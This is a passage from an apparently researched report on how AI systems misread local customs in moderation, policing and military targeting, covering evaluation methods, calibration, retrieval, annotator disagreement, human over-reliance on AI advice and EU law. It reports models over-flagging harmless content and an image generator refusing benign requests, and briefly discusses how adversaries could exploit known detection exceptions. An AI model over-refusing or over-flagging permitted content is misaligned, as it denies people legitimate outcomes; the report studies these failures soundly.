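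Many researchers use another AI system to mark the answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. The judge in *Pluralis* combined several models, but it missed 61–68% of the violations that people had found in the safer systems. If a system gave 30 unsafe answers, a judge like this would catch about ten. Parrish and colleagues recommend using the judge only for sorting and analysis. Local people would still have to mark a random sample of the answers, including ones the judge had passed.

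The test should also check calibration in each place. Testers can take all the scenes that a system rated about 70% likely to be hostile and count how many were. This would have exposed the problem in the earlier example of a thousand scenes. They should use the random sample for this check, because threats are far too common in the second collection.

A filter threshold that works in one place may also fail in another. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests safety filters on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that a fixed threshold worked poorly. The filters often failed to separate sensitive content from content that was clearly safe or clearly harmful. Testers should report results at several thresholds.

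### How many cases are enough?

If a system misreads 1% of harmless gatherings, the chance that it gets through n independent gatherings without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 gatherings:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. By the rule of three, the upper limit after n cases with no errors is about 3/n. If the system makes one error, testers need about 473 cases instead of 299 to establish the same 1% limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models.

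Each group or region needs its own 300 test cases. If testers spread 300 cases over five regions and find no errors, the 60 cases in each region are only enough to put its error rate below about 5%. Testers need 300 harmless cases per region to measure false alarms and another 300 harmful ones to measure misses, so five regions would take at least 3,000 cases.

The test cases must be independent. Three hundred frames from one wedding video are closer to one case than to 300, and ten weddings in the same village may share music, clothes and a courtyard. The cases must also resemble those the system will meet in use, or the 1% limit won't apply there.

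An error rate of 1% can still be far too high. At that rate, a system that watches 10,000 harmless gatherings could produce 100 false alarms. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 harmless gatherings with no false alarms, and the region may not have that many weddings in several years.

Difficult cases can reveal a bad system much faster than routine ones. Kaur gives an illustration in which a dangerous system fails a difficult trial 90% of the time and an acceptable one fails it 10% of the time. If the dangerous system fails one in 1,000 routine trials and the acceptable one fails one in 2,000, passing a single difficult trial is as much evidence of safety as passing about 4,400 routine ones. A few well-chosen look-alikes could therefore be enough to rule out a bad system. They can't replace the random sample, though, because they don't measure how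 often the system will make mistakes in ordinary use.

### Testing again after deployment

A test result goes out of date as customs, laws and threats change. Parrish and colleagues describe their labels as a record of one moment and plan to collect new ones for later versions. Loftus worries that military software, which learned to look for car bombs during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, may still treat people who load containers into a car as suspicious. Victims of both the 2021 Kabul strike and the 2023 strike on the Hijazi family in Lebanon had loaded jugs of water. Loftus suspects that software flagged them for this reason, but acknowledges that the public doesn't know how the attackers selected either target.

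Testers should repeat the test after every major software update or change of camera, and whenever the system moves to a new district. They should also keep checking random cases that the system did not flag, because misses don't trigger alerts.

When something goes wrong, the record should separate cultural errors from other kinds. Investigators could ask four questions:

| Question | Type of error if the answer is no | Example |
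|---|---|---|
| Did the system recognise what was there? | Recognition | It labels a wedding procession as a crowd |
| Did it give the scene its local meaning? | Cultural meaning | It labels celebratory gunfire as an attack |
| Did it have the facts needed to decide? | Missing or outdated data | A database lists the school in Minab as a military site |
| Did people handle the output correctly? | Human or procedural | Police go to a school after staff have cancelled the alert |

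One incident can involve several of these errors, and only someone who knows the area can reliably answer the second question. Separate answers are more useful than a single verdict such as "human error". Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* warns that this verdict may overlook how AI systems affect the way people process intelligence and make decisions.

*Pluralis* partly separates cultural errors from other errors. It sorts failures by cultural cause, such as dialect, religion or tensions between communities, and uses another AI model to count ungrammatical and inaccurate answers. Between 20% and 35% of the answers to English questions contained an inaccuracy, such as misidentifying the picture, compared with 26–44% in the other languages. The closest example for a system in use is the 2022 review of Meta's Arabic and Hebrew moderation, which distinguished problems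 with dialects from biased rules and a clerical mistake. No public audit of a police or military system appears to separate cultural errors from others.

### Is military testing keeping up?

*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it and that "in practice, the battlefield has become a testing ground". Engineers can verify some conventional systems mathematically, but AI is difficult to verify this way, so they rely on simulations and trials that cover only part of what might happen.

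Human Rights Watch warned that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It cited a report that Ukraine had opened its battlefield data to its allies' AI models. Footage from Ukraine may be excellent for testing whether a system recognises Russian tanks, but it is unlikely to show whether the system would recognise an Afghan wedding. The organisation wants governments to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place, and to develop shared good practice for testing.

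Armies may test more thoroughly than outsiders know. They have a reason for secrecy, because an enemy could exploit a published list of weaknesses. But they could let independent experts with security clearance examine the tests, and publish error rates without the details. Without something like this, the public can't tell whether an army tested a system carefully or didn't test it at all.

Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that testing the model alone isn't enough. Officers may have only seconds to review a target, and may trust the software too much under pressure. A useful test would therefore include the officers, the screens they use, the chain of command and the real pace of work. AI companies' own safety tests generally don't cover military decision support or the law of war.

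The Pentagon has published one relevant result. Its centre for civilian protection said it had developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time spent checking information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster checks aren't necessarily accurate. The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025, leaving far fewer people to do further tests.

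### A pass-or-fail test for protected emblems

Loftus proposes a pass-or-fail test that armies could introduce soon, in which targeting software fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. The emblems are the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, which mark people and objects that international law protects. According to Loftus, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting software recognise aid workers, and these emblems appear to be missing from the training data or treated as background.

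Before using a system in a new region, commanders would also have to confirm that it had been tested with local aid organisations and civilian conditions in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross would help set standards and training data. Congress would require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting software was involved when civilians were harmed.

A protected emblem such as the red crescent is a good place to start because its legal meaning is the same everywhere, so testers don't have to settle a local dispute about the right answer. The test should include look-alikes such as the Turkish flag, which has a white crescent and a star on red, while the emblem is a red crescent on white. It should also include lawful targets with no emblem, because otherwise software that never recommended a strike would pass.

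The type of camera could make the test harder. CNA, an American research organisation, also suggested using AI to spot protected symbols and alert operators, but noted that many battlefield sensors rely on infrared, which makes coloured emblems harder to see. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a signal that machines could detect across several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to prevent fighters from misusing it. Loftus thinks such proposals are still too technically demanding for wide use. Many aid organisations also use their own logos, which vary far more than the official emblems, and civilians such as guests at a village wedding have no emblem.

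## What reduces misreading, and at what cost?

Wedding guests carry no emblem, so a system will leave them alone only if it interprets the scene correctly or declines to act on it. Developers have tried several ways to improve the interpretation, but all of them help less than their average scores suggest.

### Local training data

The most direct remedy is to train a model on more examples of the customs it misreads. Yerukola and colleagues did this with NormViz-Train, a set of 64,288 generated pictures. They took descriptions of customs from CANDLE, a database built from web pages, and used GPT-4o to remove any that also appeared in their test, NormViz-Bench. An image generator drew the scenes, and the researchers kept the 20 pictures of each custom that best matched the description. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation of what each picture shows and what that means in the country concerned.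 The researchers trained the model to produce this explanation before giving its label.

| | Qwen3-VL 4B, before | After | Qwen3-VL 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both images right (%) | 14.9 | 27.7 | 19.6 | 26.7 |
| F1, offensive images | 12.1 | 29.8 | 19.3 | 35.0 |
| F1, meaningful images | 59.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| F1, neutral images | 41.3 | 62.6 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| F1, real photographs | 28.2 | 36.4 | 32.6 | 35.9 |

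Both models overtook Gemini 3 Flash (25.3%), but they still failed on more than 70% of the pairs. They got much better at identifying neutral and offensive scenes but hardly improved on meaningful ones. Even the improved scores for offensive images are low, since a model that called every image offensive would score about 31.

The benefits also varied by region. The smaller model gained 15 to 25 percentage points in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and 8 to 11 in Europe, but lost 11.5 points in Argentina. A developer who retrains a model for one region therefore has to retest it in the others.

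Nobody checked the training pictures by hand, so any mistakes GPT-4o or the image generator made about a custom went into the training data. Real photographs would avoid some of these mistakes, but 64,288 of them would cost about $69,000 at the $1.08 a picture that Ramaswamy and colleagues paid for GeoDE. Events such as weddings are also harder to photograph on request than objects such as fences.

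Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested how real local data affects the way models read text. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. The researchers trained two small Arabic language models on these labels and compared them with GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger general model prompted with the annotators' definition of sexism. The overall scores were close, at 0.771 for the better small model and 0.799 for GPT-5.6 Terra, where 1 is perfect.

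GPT-5.6 Terra and the small models made very different errors. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 89 comments that most annotators and both small models labelled as not sexist. Of these, 35 were religious or modesty advice, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 as not sexist. Local labels corrected this cultural misreading, which a definition in the prompt did not, but they also led to more misses. The small models missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

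### Telling the model the place and occasion

A developer who can't retrain a model can at least name the country in the prompt. When a user asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange", as an American would. When the question mentions Japan, it correctly answers "green". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model can fail to use a local fact it has learned.

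One study tested seven models on questions that had both an American and a local answer. When given a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", models answering in English usually chose the local answer over 10 percentage points more often than models answering in the local language without that sentence. In one case the gap was 68 points. Some of the gap may come from the change of language, but a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, also removed much of it.

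Naming the country in the prompt made the models' stories more alike, and an AI judge rated them as more stereotyped. The researchers avoided this in one open model by changing its internal numbers instead of its prompt. They calculated the average difference between the numbers produced by prompts with and without a cultural setting, then added that difference while the model was writing. The stories kept their variety and became less stereotyped. This method requires access to the model's internals.

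The closest test of whether stating the occasion helps is the gesture study by Yerukola and colleagues, in which adding a scene made vision-language models over-flag even more. The scenes were chosen so that an offensive gesture would offend and a harmless one would not, which should have made the task easier. Models that read a description of the gesture did about as well as before. The image generator DALL-E 3 refused to draw 10.7% of the offensive gestures without a scene, but only 4.5% with one.

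Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also have trouble using context. The main finding of a 2026 paper is also its title, *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*.

It's also unclear whether prompts should be in the local language. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and Bachmann (2026) asked models to detect stereotypes in American, Dutch and Chinese settings, and non-English prompts seemed to help. But in Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests, English prompts did better than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the model. On hateful memes, local-language prompts raised the average score of InstructBLIP, a small open model, from 0.314 to 0.386 but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 0.621 to 0.553.

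Wang and colleagues also gave each model one typical local meme for every label. This raised InstructBLIP's score from 0.386 to 0.593, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 0.671 to 0.683. Translating the captions into English beforehand made detection worse. One Arabic meme shows a couple quarrelling, with a caption that Arabic speakers read as harmless exaggeration, roughly "you've put me off dating". The English translation, "You made me hate girls", looks like hate speech.

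The more serious risk is that a model will judge people by where they are. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models what moral values a person in a picture holds. Telling the models to consider the person's religious, national or economic setting made their answers differ more between settings. Some biases appeared even without that instruction, because the picture already showed the setting.

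The setting of an image can also mislead models. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) placed dishes in front of streets and landmarks from other places. Models' accuracy in naming a dish's country of origin fell by as much as 14 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers named the country in the background. Irawan and colleagues traced similar errors in their test with flags to the model's attention shifting away from the object. Kim and colleagues found that training on mixed scenes made models more consistent, so training can correct at least part of this weakness.

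For the village wedding, naming the province could help or do harm. A model may have learned that people there fire rifles at weddings, but its training data probably also included a lot of news about insurgents there. If the association with insurgents is stronger, naming the province will make "hostile" more likely.

### Looking up customs at the time of decision

In retrieval, a search program finds the document in a library that most closely matches the picture, and the model receives that text along with the picture and the question. *RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions about pictures from eight countries, using Wikipedia articles that people had checked for relevance. Average accuracy across 17 vision-language models rose from 67.1% to 73.3%.

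Small models gained most from the added Wikipedia text. Qwen3-VL 2B rose from 37.8% to 69.4%, while GPT-4.1 slipped from 86.6% to 86.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that large models have already learned most of what the text contains. One older model, LLaVA-OneVision, fell from 62.7% to 50.2%.

The result also depended on the search program. The best one ranked a relevant article first 72% of the time. With the weakest, average accuracy was 66.1%, slightly lower than with no retrieval. Longer extracts added little, and most models still did poorly on questions about Nigeria and Indonesia. Retrieval may help least with the cultures that models handle worst, because Wikipedia covers some cultures much better than others.

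Web search gives a model broader coverage than specialised databases do. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with and without it. When asked which sports team is the most popular in Ethiopia, the model chose Real Madrid without web search and "coffee" with it. "Coffee" is correct, because Ethiopian Coffee is a football club. Web search raised the model's accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. Specialised databases did less well, partly because they had gaps. In two of them, 19% and 25% of the entries were about the United States. Database searches also often returned a text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the right situation but the wrong country.

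As a side effect, web search made the model choose a stereotyped nationality considerably more often in another test. The model had to guess the nationality of someone described only as "a fighter", with Afghan and Filipino among the options. The right answer to every such question was that the model was unsure.

A targeting system that searches for articles about armed men in an Afghan province could find mostly reports about insurgents, and no article would show whether a wedding is taking place there that day.

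### Training on disagreement

If two of three annotators call a comment sexist, the usual training procedure records it as 100% sexist. Developers can instead train on the spread of votes, so the model's target is 67%.

The best evidence that training on the spread of annotators' votes changes decisions comes from *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026). Enthymemes are arguments that leave something unstated, and annotators disagree most about the implicit ones. A model trained on the spread of votes found 70.6% of these, compared with 60.8% for a model trained on majority labels. The paper notes that the two models also had different training objectives, so the gain may not come entirely from the votes.

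Studies of offensive language found less benefit. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's 16 comparisons, no method of training on disagreement clearly changed how often the small models matched the majority. Training on the spread of annotators' labels mostly brought the models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but took them further away on unanimous ones. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, accuracy was 69.1% with either kind of label. When the model made mistakes on posts where annotators disagreed over whether the content was hateful or merely offensive, giving it a separate output for each annotator lowered its average confidence from 71% to 49.5%. That is an improvement, but its accuracy on all disputed posts also fell, from 57.9% to 54.5%.

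These results may understate the practical benefit. Bazaid and Zubiaga counted a comment as flagged if the model gave it at least 50%, and a two-to-one vote falls on the same side of that threshold with either kind of label. But if a platform removes only comments that its model rates above 90%, it would remove a comment with a two-to-one vote to flag if the model had learned to rate it 100%, and leave it up if the model had learned 67%.

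The method suits questions of judgement, such as whether a joke is sexist, but not questions of fact, because two votes out of three for "attack" don't make an attack 67% likely.

### When to act and when to abstain

A threshold such as 90% should follow from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful. If the system acts, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it does nothing, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper choice only if

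(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the probability threshold for identifying someone as a fighter is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1. Someone has to decide how many missed fighters are as bad as one dead wedding guest, and that person is unlikely to be among those at risk.

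Abstention lets the system pass a case to a person. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 9, a miss 1 and a review 0.5, and assume, generously, that the reviewer is always right. Let p be the probability that action is warranted. Acting has a lower expected loss than a review only if (1 − p) × 9 is below 0.5, which requires p to be above about 94.4%. Doing nothing has a lower expected loss than a review only if p is below 50%. The system should send all cases in between to the reviewer.

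This calculation works only if p, the system's estimate of the probability that a scene is hostile, is accurate. Suppose the system rates 100 scenes as 95% likely to be hostile. If that rating is correct, acting on all of them produces five false alarms, at a cost of 45, while doing nothing produces 95 misses, at a cost of 95, so the system should act. But if only 2% of such scenes are hostile in the new setting, acting produces 98 false alarms, at a cost of 882, while doing nothing produces two misses, at a cost of 2. Abstention doesn't help because 95% is above the 94.4% limit, so the system acts without human review.

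Testers therefore have to calibrate the model locally before they set any threshold. They can count what share of the local scenes rated at about 95% were hostile and replace the rating with that share. If only the base rate has changed, they can instead correct the rating by multiplying the model's odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. With the base rates from the earlier example of a thousand armed men (70% hostile in training, 2% in the new district), a rating of 95% drops to about 14%. If the meaning of the scene has changed too, testers need local labels to find the true figure.

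Calibration makes the system more cautious but doesn't help it tell attacks from weddings. If it can't distinguish between 100 scenes, two of which are attacks, it will correctly give each one a 2% chance of being an attack and act on none of them, missing both attacks.

Models can decline to answer when a prompt is obviously missing information. Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of their questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt didn't mention a country. Models have more trouble detecting that people would disagree about a case that looks complete. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how well models could pick out the comments that had split their annotators, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.672. GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 0.536 and 0.620, often no better than a simple program that looks only at which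 words occur. Reviewing every disputed comment would also be a lot of work, since the annotators split on 34.1% of the comments.

Comparing two very different models may work better. On 197 of the 1,347 test comments, both small Arabic models gave one answer and GPT-5.6 Terra gave the other, with or without examples in its prompt. There are only two labels, so one side was wrong each time. A person who reviewed these comments, about 15% of the total, would have a chance to correct all 197 errors. On another 48 comments, all the models made the same mistake, so this check would miss them. Bazaid and Zubiaga didn't test disagreement as a rule for abstaining, but based on their counts, it seems worth testing. It would probably work less well with two models trained on the same data.

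### Limiting what the system may do alone

A more reliable safeguard is to let a system act automatically only on things whose meaning doesn't depend on custom. For example, software could block a strike when it detects a red crescent or a child near the target. But roadside prayer, a rifle in the air or a group of young men should never be enough to trigger an action.

Developers can check whether something belongs on the automatic list by asking people from several places to label the same examples and say what the response should be. People need to agree on the response as well as the label, because those who all recognise a kirpan as a blade may still disagree about whether to stop its owner. The list will be short, and reasons to stop will be easier to find for it than reasons to attack or arrest.

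Restrictions let more harmful cases through or leave them waiting for a person. Meta's lenient rule for the Odal rune, for example, left a white supremacist post online until Meta was selecting cases for its Oversight Board. An army that stopped treating groups of armed men as targets would spare weddings but might fail to stop an ambush. Whether that is acceptable depends on the same harms as the threshold, but at least a restriction doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence.

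### Surveillance, exploitation and local disputes

An army needs aerial footage of local weddings to recognise one from the air. To know about a wedding in advance, it also needs a list of who is getting married and where. The list could prevent a strike, but the army could also use it to find a guest it wants to kill.

Removing names and faces protects people only partly. Bazaid and Zubiaga downloaded 77,603 public comments to build their set of 6,731, and replaced the usernames in them with a placeholder. Li and colleagues blurred the faces in their pictures. In a small village, however, the date and place of a wedding are enough to identify the family. Generated pictures like those in NormViz-Train avoid this problem, which is a good reason to accept some of their mistakes. Paying volunteers for photographs is another option, provided the pictures stay out of intelligence databases.

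Labelling can also harm the people who do it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* recommends that members of targeted communities judge posts about them, but warns that this exposes them to repeated slurs and threats. It asks for fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support. For their gesture dataset, Yerukola and colleagues asked each person to judge only five to seven gestures and paid $15 an hour.

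People who mean harm can exploit any exception they know about. In the earlier example, a model had learned to divide the odds of hostility by 50 when it detected festive dress. If fighters dressed as wedding guests so often that festive dress became as common in hostile scenes as at celebrations, the cue would be worthless, but the model would still divide by 50 and miss the fighters. If the army responded by ignoring festive dress, real wedding guests would lose their protection.

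Keeping exceptions secret would make them harder to exploit, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results could help people evade detection, and argue that the benefit to developers and platforms outweighs the risk. Basing exceptions on evidence that is hard to fake also helps. For example, fighters can put on festive clothes much more easily than they can get several families to confirm a fake wedding.

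Finally, local people may disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that members of the same community have different attitudes to slurs that their group has reclaimed. The three Moroccan annotators in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study each labelled between 33% and 55% of the comments as sexist. On the Moroccan test comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter annotators 83–85% of the time and with the most lenient one 73%, so how much it seems to over-flag depends partly on which annotator it is compared with. Each dialect had two male annotators and one female, all aged 20 to 31, so the men could outvote the only woman on whether a comment was sexist.

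In a conflict, a local expert may belong to one side. Someone from a rival village who labels a wedding procession "hostile" may have made an honest mistake or may want revenge. Asking people from both villages would reveal the disagreement about the label, although it wouldn't show who was right.

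## Do human reviewers and legal duties catch these errors?

A human reviewer can correct a system's cultural misreading only if they know the practice, see something the system didn't, have time to use that knowledge and have the authority to overrule the system.

A reviewer who has never heard of celebratory gunfire would look at the village wedding and see men with rifles, which matches the model's output. A reviewer who knows the custom may still have to phone someone in the valley to check whether there is a wedding that day, which takes minutes when there may be only seconds to decide. The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the strike and a way to reach everyone who might carry it out. In Baltimore County, staff judged the image correctly and cancelled the alert, but the principal missed the cancellation.

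Formal authority to overrule a system may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overruling a system must not damage a reviewer's career, as it easily can where managers count how many cases each person clears. It also recommends that reviewers' training include cases where the system is known to be wrong. An army could, for example, run an exercise that includes recordings of weddings its software had labelled hostile, and see which officers object.

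### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. In the 359-person experiment described in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, people who consulted the assistant followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and still followed it 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

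In another experiment, the researchers offered half of 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted most of it. Targeting officers rarely find out that quickly whether the men in the video were wedding guests.

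Soldiers did much better in a task closer to targeting. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After giving an answer, the cadets usually received advice that they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their minds. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task three years earlier.

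In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9% of trials with AI advice, and cadets in 3.9%. Those trials appear to include ones where the AI was right. If about half of the advice was wrong, as the design implies, the rates for wrong advice alone would be roughly double, still far below 79.8%.

Part of the difference may be that Kahn's participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, while someone who consults an assistant about a puzzle may not have an answer yet. If so, moderators and targeting officers should record their own judgement of a case before the software shows them its label. This takes extra time, and it can't help a reviewer who at first misreads the case in the same way as the software.

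The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick to their first answer. The researchers give more weight to the cadets' military training and knowledge of AI, but the study can't separate the effects of these from skill at recognising aircraft. To judge customs, reviewers need to know the customs themselves, which neither military training nor a course on AI necessarily teaches.

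Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser, human or AI, was extensively trained and tested for the task. That is sensible if the tests resembled the case at hand, but an officer may also defer to a well-tested system in a place where nobody tested it. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A system that recognises tanks very well could therefore make its users less likely to notice when it misreads a wedding.

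The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. If a moderator can confirm a removal with one click but has to write an explanation to restore a post, more wrongful removals will probably stand.

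Experts seem to defer less to AI systems, at least in their own field. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found that people relied too much on automated advice and four did not. In those four, experts did tasks that fitted their normal work, while many of the others used paid online participants who had no stake in the answer. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer.

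*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on medical image analysis, reports that earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people defer more to AI. In Shaw and Nave's research, a 30-second limit generally lowered accuracy, and people kept relying on the assistant. A longer deadline would help most where the reviewer can use the extra time well, for example by calling the village.

None of these experiments asked anyone to interpret a gesture or a ceremony, so the percentages don't apply to cultural misreadings. People can also err by rejecting good advice, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they disregarded what their computer showed. A reviewer who overruled every alarm would never mistake a wedding for an attack, but would also miss every real attack.

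### Why a second opinion can add so little

Organisations often count the people who check a decision, but the checks only help if the people make different mistakes from the system. The chance that an error gets through is

P(system wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the system is wrong)

Suppose a system labels 300 of 1,000 harmless celebrations as hostile (the figures are invented). A reviewer from the region misreads 5% of those 300, so 15 errors remain. Another reviewer, who learned about the region from the kind of news reports that trained the model, misreads 90% of them, so 270 remain. If the two reviewers are equally good at spotting tanks and trucks, a general accuracy test would not show this difference.

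A third person with the same background as the second reviewer would hardly help, and one reviewer from the valley would help more than several from the capital. If the third person also misreads 90% of the scenes, between 240 and 270 errors remain, depending on how much the two people's mistakes overlap.

Checks can also fail because each person relies on the one before. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. The evidence against her was a facial recognition match, so this was mistaken identity and not a cultural error. A prosecutor's office brought charges, and jails in two states held her for more than five months before a judge dismissed the case, although she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. It isn't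 clear how much anyone checked before the arrest, but the number of officials involved did not prevent her long detention.

### Bringing in people who know

Reviewers who speak the language are the most direct remedy, and one could have prevented the 2017 arrest over "good morning". They can often catch an error before it does any harm, and each can handle many cases. But someone who speaks a language may not know a particular dialect or way of life. In the Israeli case of the word for "payment", a person checked the translation and at first missed the error. Native speakers are also hard to hire quickly in a crisis, when platforms and armies need them most.

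Regional experts have deeper knowledge and more time, but moderators escalate only the cases they recognise as difficult. A moderator who believes that every Kolovrat is a neo-Nazi sign has no reason to escalate one. Similarly, a model will not abstain when it is confidently wrong. Platforms could catch some of these errors by sending experts a random sample of decisions that nobody questioned. If moderators misread a symbol in 500 of 100,000 removals, a 1% sample would contain about five of those mistakes, which may be enough for an expert to notice the pattern.

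Cultural advisers can help an army before it selects a target. SIPRI suggests involving them when developers process data and design algorithms, so they can question assumptions such as "groups of young men with rifles are fighters". They could also tell planners when the wedding season starts. But they can't keep up with the fastest campaigns. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a day would take 167 hours of work, so seven advisers would have to be on duty around the clock.

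Advisers also face a conflict of loyalties. The US Army's Human Terrain System placed social scientists with brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2007. The American Anthropological Association's executive board objected that year, partly because the army could use what local people told the researchers to select targets. An adviser who knows about a local wedding may also know which family is sheltering a commander.

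People affected by a decision usually know best what they meant, and an appeal lets them explain it. A man whose greeting was mistranslated can do so in one sentence. But appeals come after the harm, and people can only appeal decisions they know about. Appeals also don't catch hateful posts that a system missed, because the writers won't appeal. Even when someone does appeal, it won't help if the next reviewer shares the first one's misunderstanding or has to apply the same bad rule.

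People killed in a strike cannot appeal. Survivors and relatives can ask for an investigation or compensation, and their accounts may correct the record and prevent a later mistake. But local knowledge can save the wedding guests only if it reaches the decision-makers before the attack.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an explicit legal duty to prevent cultural misreading. Under Article 10(4), the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must take account of features particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is meant to be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A supplier who trained a system on footage from one region and sold it for use in another would struggle to meet this requirement.

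The article doesn't mention culture or specify who should label the data. A supplier could collect many pictures from the right place but have outsiders label them, which would reproduce the misreading. The supplier also defines the intended purpose, and a vague definition such as "detecting threats in public places" makes it harder to tell which setting the data should match.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Competence could reasonably include knowledge of local customs, but the Act doesn't say so.

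For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. A second reviewer can catch the first one's careless errors, but helps much less if both make the same mistake.

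These duties apply only to high-risk uses. The Act's list of such uses includes several in policing and border control, such as lie detectors and similar tools, so it would cover a system like iBorderCtrl. It doesn't include ordinary content moderation. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but during 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. So a police force that buys a system in December 2026 can't yet rely on Article 10(4) to make the supplier show that its data fit the setting.

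The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require suitable training data for the systems most likely to kill someone by misreading a custom. It would cover the same software if a police force used it for ordinary law enforcement.

The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires platforms to give users reasons for removing a post and to disclose whether they used automated means to decide. Users can complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, though the law doesn't require them to know the user's dialect.

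Platforms must also report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break down the accuracy figures by official language of the member states, and report the number and linguistic expertise of their human moderators for each language. Meta declined when the Oversight Board asked it to publish its classifiers' accuracy in different languages, but a platform of its size is legally required to report those figures for languages such as Polish and Maltese.

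The breakdown leaves out dialects, as well as Arabic and Hebrew, the languages at the centre of the 2021 dispute, because neither is an official language of any EU country. Figures based on the moderators' own decisions would also miss any misunderstanding that the moderators share with the software. The figures could still show that a platform's software does much worse in one European language than in another, which is more than outsiders can learn about most of the world.

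### Arrests based on a machine's conclusion

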